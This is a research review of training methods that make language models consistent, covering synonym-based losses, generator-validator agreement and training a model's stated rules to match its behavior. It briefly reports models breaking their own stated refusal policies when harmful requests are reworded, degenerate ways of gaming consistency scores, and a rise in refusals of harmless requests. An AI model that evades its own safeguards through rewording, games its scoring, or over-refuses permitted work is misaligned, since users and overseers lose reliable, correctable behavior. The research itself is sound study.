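| Model | Next-token | Synonyms | Random synonyms | Next-token, then contrastive | Synonyms, then contrastive | Random, then contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
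| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Falcon 3 1B | 54.4 | 55.1 | 50.6 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 |

Contrastive training raised every score far more than the concept loss had, and it erased the differences between the models. Even the Qwen model trained on random synonyms matched the others. This suggests that the earlier differences came mostly from how easily cosine similarity could detect meaning in the vectors, rather than from what the models had learned.

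Applying the concept loss to a single word in each passage improved the similarity scores about as much as applying it to every eligible word. A few thousand synonym sets can't teach a model the synonyms of a whole language, so the training probably changed how the vectors are arranged overall.

### Knowledge questions and perplexity

The concept loss also improved average results on 15 tasks that use a model's vectors to classify, cluster or match short texts. On multiple-choice questions about science and general facts, the models trained with it did slightly better than all the baselines. On commonsense questions, such as which of two methods for a household task would work, they did no better than models given further next-token training.

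Compared with next-token training, the concept loss lowered perplexity on the nouns, verbs and adjectives it covered, but raised perplexity over all tokens by about one or two points. The improvement on the covered words is surprising, because with λ at 1 the loss gives the exact word no extra weight.

However, synonyms aren't necessary for that improvement. Ordinary next-token training with content words weighted five times as heavily as usual reduced perplexity on those words more than the concept loss did. It produced lower similarity scores, though, so the synonyms did help with those.

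None of these tests measured concept coherence. The researchers did not ask a model to define a concept, produce an example and then judge that example, and they did not test free generation. Good similarity scores show that a model represents "placed" and "positioned" similarly, which is a small part of using a concept consistently.

### A fixed vocabulary of concepts

Zhang and colleagues build a new synonym set each time a word occurs, so nothing connects the set for "safety" in one sentence with the set for "protection" in another. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) instead uses a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts. "Safety", "protection" and "security" all belong to concept 1450 in every text and for every model.

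To build this vocabulary, they collected words in context from educational web pages. They got synonyms for each word from two large language models and WordNet, a dictionary organized by meaning, and used a third language model to keep those that fit the sentence. For each of 5,939 common words, an algorithm grouped similar sets of synonyms into senses. It then merged senses of different words into concepts if they shared enough synonyms. The median concept has 20 words, and a word can belong to several concepts.

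During training, Conceptizer converts a model's probabilities for words into probabilities for concepts. It divides each word's probability equally among the concepts that include it, then adds up the shares for each concept. In one training text, the words "practice the following sun" come before "safety". Before training, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave "safety" and "protection" 32.1 percent each. "Safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22, so together they gave concept 1450

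32.1/9 + 32.1/22 ≈ 5.0 percent

Other words brought the total to 5.2 percent. The target for concept 1450 was 68.7 percent, based on the observed word and the synonyms accepted for that sentence. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's probabilities for all concepts. Zheng and Shani add it to the next-token loss with a weight of 0.6, along with a term that keeps the model's other predictions close to the original ones.

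A fixed vocabulary can also reward the wrong meaning. In "light water reactor", "light" means ordinary water rather than heavy water, but the target for the Falcon models favored a concept about illumination. In the sun safety example, the loss also raises the scores of words such as "bunker" and "fortress" because they also belong to concept 1450. This effect is tiny when the model already gives those words a very low probability.

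### Random synonyms as a control

Zheng and Shani trained nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 families. They compared Conceptizer with three baselines: the original model, further next-token training, and a version with random synonyms. The random version gave each target word the synonyms of an unrelated word. It also assigned the observed word's own share of the target to one of that word's concepts at random.

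This control matters because a new loss can help for reasons unrelated to meaning. The concept loss applied to only about 0.2 percent of positions, but the researchers averaged it over just those positions, so each one had far more weight than an ordinary token. The random version kept the same extra weight and number of synonyms but used the wrong synonyms.

Besides the three baselines, the researchers tested a version that put the extra weight on the observed word and used no synonyms. The table compares all five versions of the smallest Llama model on text held out from training. The first two columns cover only the positions where the concept loss would apply. The synonym probability is a geometric mean of the synonyms' combined probability, excluding the observed word. The last column gives average accuracy on four sets of science questions.

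| Training | Perplexity, target words | Synonym probability | Perplexity, all tokens | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,230 | 0.19% | 21.1 | 57.8% |
| Next-token | 1,015 | 0.22% | 17.9 | 58.2% |
| Random synonyms | about 550 | 0.31% | 19.9 | 58.8% |
| Conceptizer | 369 | 0.46% | 19.3 | 59.4% |
| Extra weight, no synonyms | 219 | 0.30% | 19.7 | 59.5% |

For all nine models, Conceptizer gave the target words and their synonyms higher probability than any of the three baselines did. But training with random synonyms also greatly improved the prediction of target words. It produced about 60 percent of Conceptizer's improvement over next-token training, measured on a logarithmic scale, so most of that improvement did not depend on having the right synonyms.

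Conceptizer did better than the version trained with random synonyms, but that doesn't show whether using correct synonyms is better than using none. The version with extra weight and no synonyms tests this, and it predicted the target words even better than Conceptizer. It also did about as well on science, sentiment and commonsense tasks in the three models the researchers tried, though with only one training run each. The clearest benefit of training with synonyms was that the model gave them higher probability, which is what the loss rewards.

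Across the nine models, Conceptizer beat next-token training by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points on science questions and by 0.5 to 1.0 on classifying sentiment, emotion and toxicity. It did not reproduce the improvement in human similarity scores, beating next-token training in only three of the nine models on nine datasets like those Zhang and colleagues used. The studies used different models, text and versions of the loss, and Conceptizer applied its loss to a far smaller share of words. These differences could explain why the results differ.

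Conceptizer comes closer than the earlier method to treating a concept as something that recurs across contexts, but its loss still scores one prediction at a time. Zheng and Shani did not test whether a model's definitions, examples and judgments agree. Synonym losses also help little with many technical concepts. The researchers found no suitable replacement for specialized terms such as "insulin", and probably none exists for "haiku" or "Nash equilibrium".

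### Predicting the next token's representation

Other methods apply the extra loss to a model's vectors, which avoids the need for lists of synonyms. In Next Implicit Token Prediction, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *NITP*, a model predicts both the next token and a vector that represents it. The target vector comes from one of the model's own early layers after it has read that token. It therefore reflects the context, so "bank" can have different targets in texts about rivers and money. The extra loss is

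1 − cos(predicted vector, target vector)

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model from scratch. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, was 21.0 percent with the extra loss and 15.3 percent without it. The extra loss increased computation by about 2 percent.

Such a loss can have a degenerate solution, in which the model minimizes it without learning anything useful about what comes next. When a smaller model was trained to match the current token's vector instead of the next one's, it did so almost perfectly, and the extra loss fell to about 0.03. But its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 18.8 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for ordinary training and 23.6 percent for the version that predicted the next token's vector.

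These experiments measured benchmark accuracy and the arrangement of the vectors. They don't show whether the model used any concept more consistently.

### Looking several steps ahead

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* comes closest to measuring coherence, because it uses the Manhattan taxi test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. The paper begins with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. This training favors similar representations for routes that lead to the same later turns.

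Training a model to predict more than one step ahead can also teach it false connections. In a small example, the training data contained two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. A model that learned to predict two steps ahead gave a higher score to a step from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so training the model to reach E from A strengthened the steps from A to both C and D.

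Latent semantic enhancement is meant to prevent such shortcuts. When the model predicts a token several steps ahead, it also has to predict the internal state it will have just before that token, after reading the actual tokens in between. Another loss term pulls this predicted state toward the token's embedding. Unlike the synonym losses, this method compares the model's internal states at different points in a text. But it doesn't compare two routes to the same place, the way the taxi test does.

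On artificial maps, the method reduced illegal shortcuts but did not eliminate them. On one random network of 100 locations, the probability of an illegal shortcut was 0.0027 percent with next-token training, 0.0104 percent when the model predicted four tokens, and 0.0063 percent with the extra terms.

The researchers then trained models on shortest taxi routes. The third column of the table shows what share of the differences a model drew between places were real. A perfect model would score 1 in the first three columns and 100 percent in the last.

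| Training | Same continuations from the same place | Real differences recognized | Differences drawn that were real | Valid routes, 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.210 | 0.357 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.182 | 0.293 | 71.6% |
| Four tokens, extra terms | 0.135 | 0.213 | 0.327 | 72.7% |
| Eight tokens, extra terms | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 73.3% |

With the extra loss terms, the models behaved more consistently at the same place and handled detours slightly better. These gains are small, about twice the measurement uncertainty. The model that predicted eight tokens also became worse at telling places apart, with the third score falling from 0.357 to 0.285. A model can seem more consistent partly because it treats different places as the same.

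The extra loss terms changed the model's vectors much more than its behavior. For pairs of routes that led to the same place and had the same destination, the average cosine similarity between the model's vectors rose from 0.69 to 0.85, while the score for allowing the same continuations rose only from 0.108 to 0.143. In the original taxi test, training on random walks instead of shortest paths improved this score much more, using the same loss function.

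## Training a model to agree with its own judgments

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false, it answered "False". In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) call a model a generator when it produces an answer and a validator when it judges one. The generator-validator gap is the mismatch between a model's responses in these two roles. Mancoridis and colleagues measured the same kind of gap by having models judge their own haiku.

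*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but the model answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Suppose the probability of "fruit" is 0.4 and the probability of "no" is 0.7. If the model samples its answers, it will call olives a fruit and then reject that answer 28 percent of the time.

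### Agreement across wordings

The first of these methods trained a model to give the same answer when a question is reworded. Elazar and colleagues continued training BERT with an extra loss that penalizes differences between its predictions for every pair of wordings of the same fact.

The obvious penalty would apply whenever the top answers differ. But a top answer changes in a single jump, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of all the candidate answers, using the two-sided Kullback-Leibler divergence:

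difference = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of answer i under the two wordings. If one wording gives NBC 0.8 and ABC 0.2, and the other gives NBC 0.4 and ABC 0.6, the difference is 0.72. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The researchers summed the differences for all pairs, multiplied the sum by λ and added it to BERT's ordinary loss.

They trained on three relations, including which network first aired a show, and tested on 25 others.

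| Further training | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Both measures rose on relations that the training did not cover, although the ordinary loss alone produced almost half of the gain in consistency. With only the consistency loss, BERT became much more consistent, but its accuracy fell below the 24.4 percent of a baseline that gives one answer per relation. The combined training did not help BERT on a reading comprehension test with reworded questions.

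### Training on answers that pass the model's own check

Li and colleagues measured how often a model's answers as a generator agree with its judgments as a validator. A validator that approves everything would agree with any generator, so they made that strategy fail. In some tasks, the model has to produce a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, then accept the first and reject the second. In others, the validator chooses between two options in random order. Guessing gives about 50 percent agreement, while GPT-4 scored 75.8 percent and Alpaca-30B, an early open model, scored 59.9 percent.

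To remedy this, the researchers have the model answer a set of questions and judge its own answers. They discard every case where the answer and the judgment disagree, fine-tune the model on the rest, and repeat the process with the improved model. The fine-tuning loss is still pointwise, because the researchers compare answers with judgments when they select the data.

The table shows Alpaca-30B before training and after three rounds. All scores are out of 100.

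| Task | Agreement | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9 → 96.5 | 66.8 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 82.9 |
| Changing an equation to reach a target | 71.2 → 97.0 | 44.1 → 47.5 | 97.0 → 96.3 |
| Staying in character | 49.0 → 98.0 | 41.8 → 83.7 | 81.7 → 99.6 |
| Trivia | 79.9 → 96.4 | 66.3 → 67.5 | 65.4 → 69.6 |
| Rewriting in a given style | 75.9 → 93.9 | 89.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 85.3 |
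| Answering harmful questions safely | 51.6 → 82.8 | 75.4 → 83.7 | 85.7 → 96.7 |

Agreement rose sharply on every task, but answer quality did not always improve as much. On trivia, the generator's score rose only 1.2 points, and fine-tuning on the unfiltered answers raised it slightly more. The third round raised average agreement from 93.0 to 94.1, while the average generator score fell from 77.5 to 73.9, mostly because of the equation task.

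Li and colleagues attribute the gains to filtering. On trivia, the answers that passed the check scored 10 percent higher than those that failed it, so the model trained on better data than it would have without filtering. Both the generator and the validator can improve if they are good at different cases, but if one is much stronger, the remaining data mainly reflect its ability and only the weaker one can learn from them.

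Agreement also rose outside the training set, from 65.9 to 87.1 percent for new writing styles, from 71.4 to 86.1 percent for another set of trivia questions, and from 75.3 to 89.9 percent for new categories of harmful question. These tasks closely resemble the training tasks, and the figures measure agreement, not accuracy.

### Ranking likely and unlikely answers

Li and colleagues checked only answers that the model produced. RankAlign extends the check to any candidate answer, because people also use models to judge text from other sources. For example, Gemma-2-2B strongly favors "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of".

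Rodriguez and colleagues measure the gap by converting each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and correlating the generator's log-odds with the validator's. On their scale, 100 is a perfect positive correlation.

To increase the correlation, RankAlign takes two questions and checks which answer the generator finds more likely. It then trains the validator to rank them in the same order. In its simplest form the loss is

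loss = −ln[h / (h + l)]

where h is the probability of "yes" for the answer that the generator ranks higher, and l is the probability of "yes" for the other. Suppose the validator gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for olives being fruit and 0.9 for poodles being mammals, while the generator prefers "fruit" to "mammal". The loss is −ln(0.3/1.2), or 1.39. Training lowers it by making the model more willing to call olives fruit, but also less willing to call poodles mammals.

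Correlation rose by an average of 31.8 points across the models and tasks. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. The quality of its generated answers is measured by mean reciprocal rank, as for reversed facts above.

| Task | Correlation | Generator's mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a thing's category | 76.4 → 94.2 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Finding synonyms in context | 58.4 → 76.6 | 0.18 → nearly 0 |
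| Predicting the last word of a passage | 6.1 → 60.0 | 0.79 → 0.53 |
| Trivia | 19.4 → 56.8 | 0.53 → 0.10 |

For the last two tasks, the correlation covers only correct answers. The training loss applies only to yes-or-no judgments, but the generator uses the same parameters, which may be why it got worse. Two Llama models got worse only a little or not at all on these two tasks.

Transfer to other tasks was uneven. Training on categories raised the correlation for synonyms by 13.4 points in Gemma and 11.8 in Llama. But training Gemma on trivia lowered its correlation for categories by 20.3 points, and training it on last words lowered its correlation for synonyms by 26.5.

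### Correcting for common answers

The poodle example shows a flaw in comparing the two roles directly. "Mammal" is a correct but unusual way to finish the sentence, so a good generator should give it a low probability even though a good validator should accept it. Similarly, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but people say the first far more often. Holtzman, West and colleagues had already pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that expressions like "computer" and "PC" compete for probability, and they corrected for this by considering how likely each answer was to begin with.

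Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, build a similar correction into a training method called FLORA. They derive it by imagining an agent that may be unsure which answers are correct but always follows its beliefs. Let V be the probability that the agent considers a particular answer correct. When someone asks for a correct answer, the probability that it gives this one is

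G = V × a

where a is the chance that it picks the answer if it considers it correct. When someone asks for an incorrect answer, the probability is

W = (1 − V) × b

where b is the chance that it picks the answer if it considers it incorrect. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × (b / a)

The researchers can't measure b/a. They assume that a and b both depend mainly on how common the answer is, so that the ratio is close to 1. FLORA only compares answers to the same prompt, so the ratio only needs to be similar across those answers. The corrected generator score is then ln G − ln W.

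The table uses invented probabilities for the question "What's an example of a noble gas?"

| Answer | G | W | Raw score, ln G | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.5 | 0.005 | −0.69 | 4.61 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | 4.61 |
| Oxygen | 0.02 | 0.2 | −3.91 | −2.30 |

The raw score ranks oxygen, a wrong answer, above oganesson, a correct but rarely mentioned one. The corrected score ranks both noble gases above oxygen. One version of FLORA estimates W by asking the model for an incorrect answer, and the other uses the probability of the answer's text without any prompt.

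In training, the model first acts as a validator and scores two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are far enough apart, the loss raises the generator's corrected score for the preferred response relative to the other:

loss = −ln σ(corrected score of preferred response − corrected score of the other)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. FLORA also uses examples that the researchers labeled as correct or incorrect, so it doesn't rely only on the model's agreement with itself. Additional loss terms train the model to produce the correct examples and to judge both kinds correctly. FLORA skips pairs in which the validator's preference conflicts with a label.

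### FLORA's results

The main measure of the generator is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. In the noble gas example, the raw scores rank helium above oxygen but oganesson below it, so the AUROC is 50 percent. The corrected scores rank both above oxygen, which raises the AUROC to 100 percent.

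The researchers tested three tasks: following detailed instructions (such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders), completing Python functions, and naming members of a category. The table shows the better of FLORA's two versions in each case.

| Task and model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 85.1 |
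| Instructions, Qwen 3.5 9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Coding, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| Coding, Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

FLORA's largest gain over the next-best method was 7.3 points, for coding with Gemma 4. In the same test, the correlation between generator and validator rose to 76.3, 27 points above the result for a version of Li and colleagues' method. For instructions with Gemma 2, FLORA's correlation was also 27 points above the best alternative, which was the untrained model because every earlier method had lowered the correlation. For categories, RankAlign's correlations were slightly higher than FLORA's. The choice of version also matters a great deal, as the one that asks for incorrect answers scored only 60.8 percent on instructions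 with Gemma 2, well below the untrained model.

Part of the original gap came from how it was measured. Correcting the untrained Gemma 2's scores for instructions, without changing the model, raised its AUROC from 57.5 to 81.0 percent. Leaving the correction out during training lowered the final AUROC by 1.6 to 6.6 points.

A higher AUROC means that a model has become better at ranking a fixed set of responses, many of which other models wrote. The researchers did not test whether the model's own responses were correct more often. The validator's accuracy improved for coding and instructions and fell slightly for categories. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same three tasks as the training prompts, so there is no evidence yet that FLORA's gains carry over to other tasks. Only 20 of the test prompts were for instructions.

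### Choosing a consistent set of statements

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks several related statements at once. It starts with a statement from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model lists some implications of the statement and some claims that contradict it, then estimates the probability that each one is true. The method finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false without logical contradiction, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

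Suppose the model generates "penguins are mammals" and gives it a 60 percent chance of being true. It then lists one implication, "penguins feed their young milk," to which it gives 10 percent, and one contradiction, "penguins are birds," to which it gives 90 percent. There are eight ways to mark the three statements true or false. If the first is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which rules out three of the eight.

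| Penguins are mammals | They feed their young milk | They are birds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006 |
| False | True | True | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036 |
| False | True | False | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004 |
| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 |
| False | False | False | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036 |

The fourth row scores highest, so the model learns that penguins are not mammals, even though it originally rated that statement as more likely false than true. Judging each statement separately would have labeled penguins as both mammals and birds. But if the model had been confident that penguins produce milk and are not birds, the method would have reinforced the mistaken belief that they are mammals.

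Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method makes a correct answer more likely under two conditions. The model's starting answers must be right with probability at least p, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply the chance of a right answer by at least 1/p on average. For example, if 80 percent of the starting answers are right, seeing a correct related answer must multiply that chance by at least 1.25 on average.

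They tested the full method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. On a benchmark of true and false claims, training on the model's own statements raised accuracy from 71.7 to 83.5 percent without outside labels. They also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland.

| Training | Both claims called true | Both judged correctly |
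|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Starting statements only | 20.4% | 47.6% |
| Starting statements, implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 49.6% |

Contradictions fell and accuracy rose. But most of the improvement also appeared when the model trained only on its starting statements, without comparing them logically, so searching for a consistent set added little on this test.

Implications matter more when a model learns new facts. A model taught ten invented changes to the world through ordinary fine-tuning correctly answered 0.7 percent of questions about their consequences, compared with 30.0 percent after Deductive Closure Training. With 1,000 changes, the figures were 4.1 and 15.4 percent. Deductive Closure Training also raised accuracy on reversed facts about celebrities and their parents from 2.2 to 48.3 percent, although accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3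 to 87.9 percent. The model had written some of the reversed statements itself when it listed implications, so in this case the method resembles the earlier remedy of adding reversed text to the training data.

The model's logical mistakes can also enter the training data. The researchers inspected 100 of its implications and contradictions and found that about a quarter were invalid. When the model double-checked its statements, the valid share rose to 82 percent, but two thirds of the statements were discarded.

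*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a later method of this kind. The model labels a set of examples and resolves inconsistencies among the labels, then repeatedly retrains on some of the labels to revise the others. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, such methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. The same paper argues that these methods work because a pretrained model already favors answers that fit the patterns in its data, and this preference keeps it from overfitting to a few examples.

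### Which side should move

When a generator and a validator disagree, training can change either one. RankAlign moves the validator toward the generator, and suggests that the generator's probabilities may be better calibrated, meaning they more closely match how often its answers are right. RankAlign also tests the reverse, which closed less of the gap but sometimes produced better answers. When Gemma-2-2B named categories, moving the generator gave a correlation between the two of 87.1 instead of 94.2, but a mean reciprocal rank of 0.43 instead of 0.22. FLORA moves the generator toward the validator, on tasks chosen because the validator was better than the generator.

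Models are often better at judging facts than at producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models, which learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old facts sooner than the ability to recognize them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50 percent of the time, but it accepted a correct score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time. Given one correct score and one wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one in about 70 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in about 2 percent (0.20 × 0.12).

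The generator is more reliable than the validator after a fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models generated the new answer but, as validators, often accepted both the old and new answers. Training the generator to agree with such a validator could bring back the outdated answer.

Training a model to solve problems or to judge solutions can improve its performance on the other task, even without any reward for agreement between the two. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models either to solve math problems or to judge their own solutions, with rewards based on reference answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 21.7 percent of test problems after learning to judge and 20.2 percent after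 learning to solve. Its score for judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6 percent to 62.3 percent with training in judging, but only to 46.0 percent with training in solving. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training improved judgment about equally, so the difference may depend on model size.

A validator that judges other answers well may still accept too many of its own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high if it had produced that answer itself. If a model accepts 20 percent of another model's wrong answers, at these ratios it would accept between 37 and 68 percent of its own.

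## Training a model's stated rules to match its behavior

A model can state a general rule about its own behavior and then break it, whereas a generator and a validator disagree about one answer at a time. When researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B how it handles requests that involve discrimination, it answered that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes. But when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it wrote one. This resembles the failure to apply a stated definition, except that the rule describes the model itself.

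Larger models also break their own stated rules. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request, then sent them such requests. On average, OpenAI's o4-mini followed its stated policy 80.0 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 54.5 percent, DeepSeek-V3.1 29.4 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 24.5 percent. The o4-mini figure excludes 13 kinds of request for which it gave no testable policy. Most violations broke a stated policy of refusing without exception. Rewording explains many of the violations. Most of the test requests were reworded versions of 450 originals, and GPT-4.1 refused 67 percent of the originals but only 23 percent of the reworded versions.

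*Self-CTRL* describes a way to close this gap by applying the consistency function φ to a rule and a response.

### Two prompts and one score

The method uses pairs of prompts. One prompt, x_meta, is a question about how the model handles a certain kind of request, and the other, x, is a request of that kind. In separate conversations, the model answers x_meta with a rule, y_meta, and x with a response, y.

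Neither the model's response nor its stated rule appears in the prompt for the other. If the prompt for the rule included the response, the model could write a rule to fit that one case. If the prompt for the response included the rule, the model could follow it as an instruction. Either way, the two could match even if the model's usual descriptions of itself were wrong.

Explanation training raises φ by changing the rules, and behavior training raises it by changing the responses. In the example about non-Western thinkers, explanation training might produce a narrower rule that allows the argument, while behavior training might produce a refusal. The two losses are

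L_explanation = −E[φ × log p(y_meta | x_meta)]

L_behavior = −E[φ × log p(y | x)]

and the combined loss is

L = λ × L_behavior + (1 − λ) × L_explanation

Here λ divides the training between changing the model's stated rules and changing its behavior, instead of weighting an auxiliary term. At λ = 0 only the rules change, at λ = 1 only the behavior changes, and at λ = 0.5 both change.

At each step, the model writes several candidate rules and responses. The method scores each rule against the model's most likely response, and each response against its most likely rule. Training then makes a candidate more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. If four rules score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so the first becomes more likely and the last two less likely.

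### Stating the bias of a coin

The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and a hidden probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write runs of 100 flips for every coin. For 50 coins, they also trained it to state the probability of heads in a short computer program. For the other 50, they trained it only on flips. They used 40 of those 50 coins for consistency training and held out 10.

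After fine-tuning, the model could imitate the coins it knew only from flips, but it was poor at stating their biases. Consistency training then changed only the stated biases, using the score

φ = [h × ln p + t × ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

where p is the stated probability of heads, and h and t are the numbers of heads and tails in a run that the model wrote. Suppose the run is HHTHHTHHTH, which has seven heads and three tails.

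| Stated probability of heads | Calculation | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 × ln 0.2 + 0.3 × ln 0.8 | −1.19 |

The score is highest when the stated probability equals the share of heads in the run. If training could also change the flips, the model could reach the maximum score of 0 just by making every coin land heads every time and stating a probability of 1. An extra loss term kept the flips close to what they had been before.

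The researchers measured the results with R², which compares the model's errors with those of a simple guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(stated − actual)² / Σ(actual − average)²

Suppose a model states the biases of three coins that land heads 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time. Stating 0.5 for all of them gives an R² of 0, and stating 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gives 0.89. Stating 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 gives −0.29, even though the order is right. A negative R² means the model would have done better to state the average bias for every coin.

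With consistency training, the R² between the model's stated biases and its own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins used in that training, and from 0.24 to 0.64 for the held-out coins. A comparison model that had directly learned the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the held-out ones. Against the true biases, the held-out R² was 0.63 for consistency training and 0.69 for the comparison model.

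With only ten held-out coins and one training run, these small differences mean little. Before consistency training, the model had learned the 40 coins and the 10 held-out ones in the same way, yet their R² values were −0.23 and 0.24, so R² depends heavily on which coins are in the sample. The rise on the 40 coins is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Consistency also brought accuracy here, but only because the flips were already roughly right.

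### Ten kinds of sensitive request

The second experiment used natural-language rules, for which no formula can calculate φ. The requests came from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow principles such as respecting privacy. The researchers grouped the requests into ten categories, trained on 756 requests from eight of them, and held out the other two: hate speech, and requests involving children or other vulnerable people. For each category, the model had to state in two or three sentences what it would not write, what it would write and under what conditions.

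A jury of eight judges, all the same Llama model with different instructions, scored whether each response followed the rule. Four judges each followed a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other four each rejected one of those theories. The aim was to penalize vague rules, since judges with different values should disagree about whether a response is "respectful" but agree about whether it contains someone's home address. Each judge's score was the probability it gave to "yes, the response follows the rule", divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no". φ was the average of the eight scores, so four scores of 0.9 and four of 0.3 would give a φ of 0.6.

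A model could satisfy this jury by stating that it refuses everything and then doing so. So when training changed the model's behavior, the researchers added a reward for engaging with requests unless the rule called for a refusal. They also continued ordinary instruction training.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an outside auditor, read each rule and wrote some requests that the model should refuse under that rule and some that it should answer. The table shows how often the model refused the first kind, its failure rate on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless requests from real users.

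| Training | Expected refusals that occurred | HarmBench failures | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15.0% | 1–3% |
| Explanations only (λ = 0) | 92% | smaller drop than the other two | 3% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behavior only (λ = 1) | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

Changing only the model's stated rules produced one of the two best results, the rise from 36 to 92 percent. Changing only its behavior produced the other, the fall from 15.0 to 0.5 percent, but that model also refused one in ten harmless requests. The paper describes this as a small shift, though many users would notice it. Changing both the rules and the behavior came close to the best result on both measures. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original 62 percent in every version.

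The jury's scores also rose in the two held-out categories, whichever direction the training took. The training included no requests from these categories and no questions about the model's rules for them, so the model had learned more than a set of matching pairs. However, the same jury provided the training reward, so the model may partly have learned what this jury accepts.

### Rules that are easy to follow

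In early versions of the experiment, the model tended to give the same rule, such as "be safe", for every category. Asking for specific criteria and using several judges made the rules more concrete, but explanation training led the model to another easy solution.

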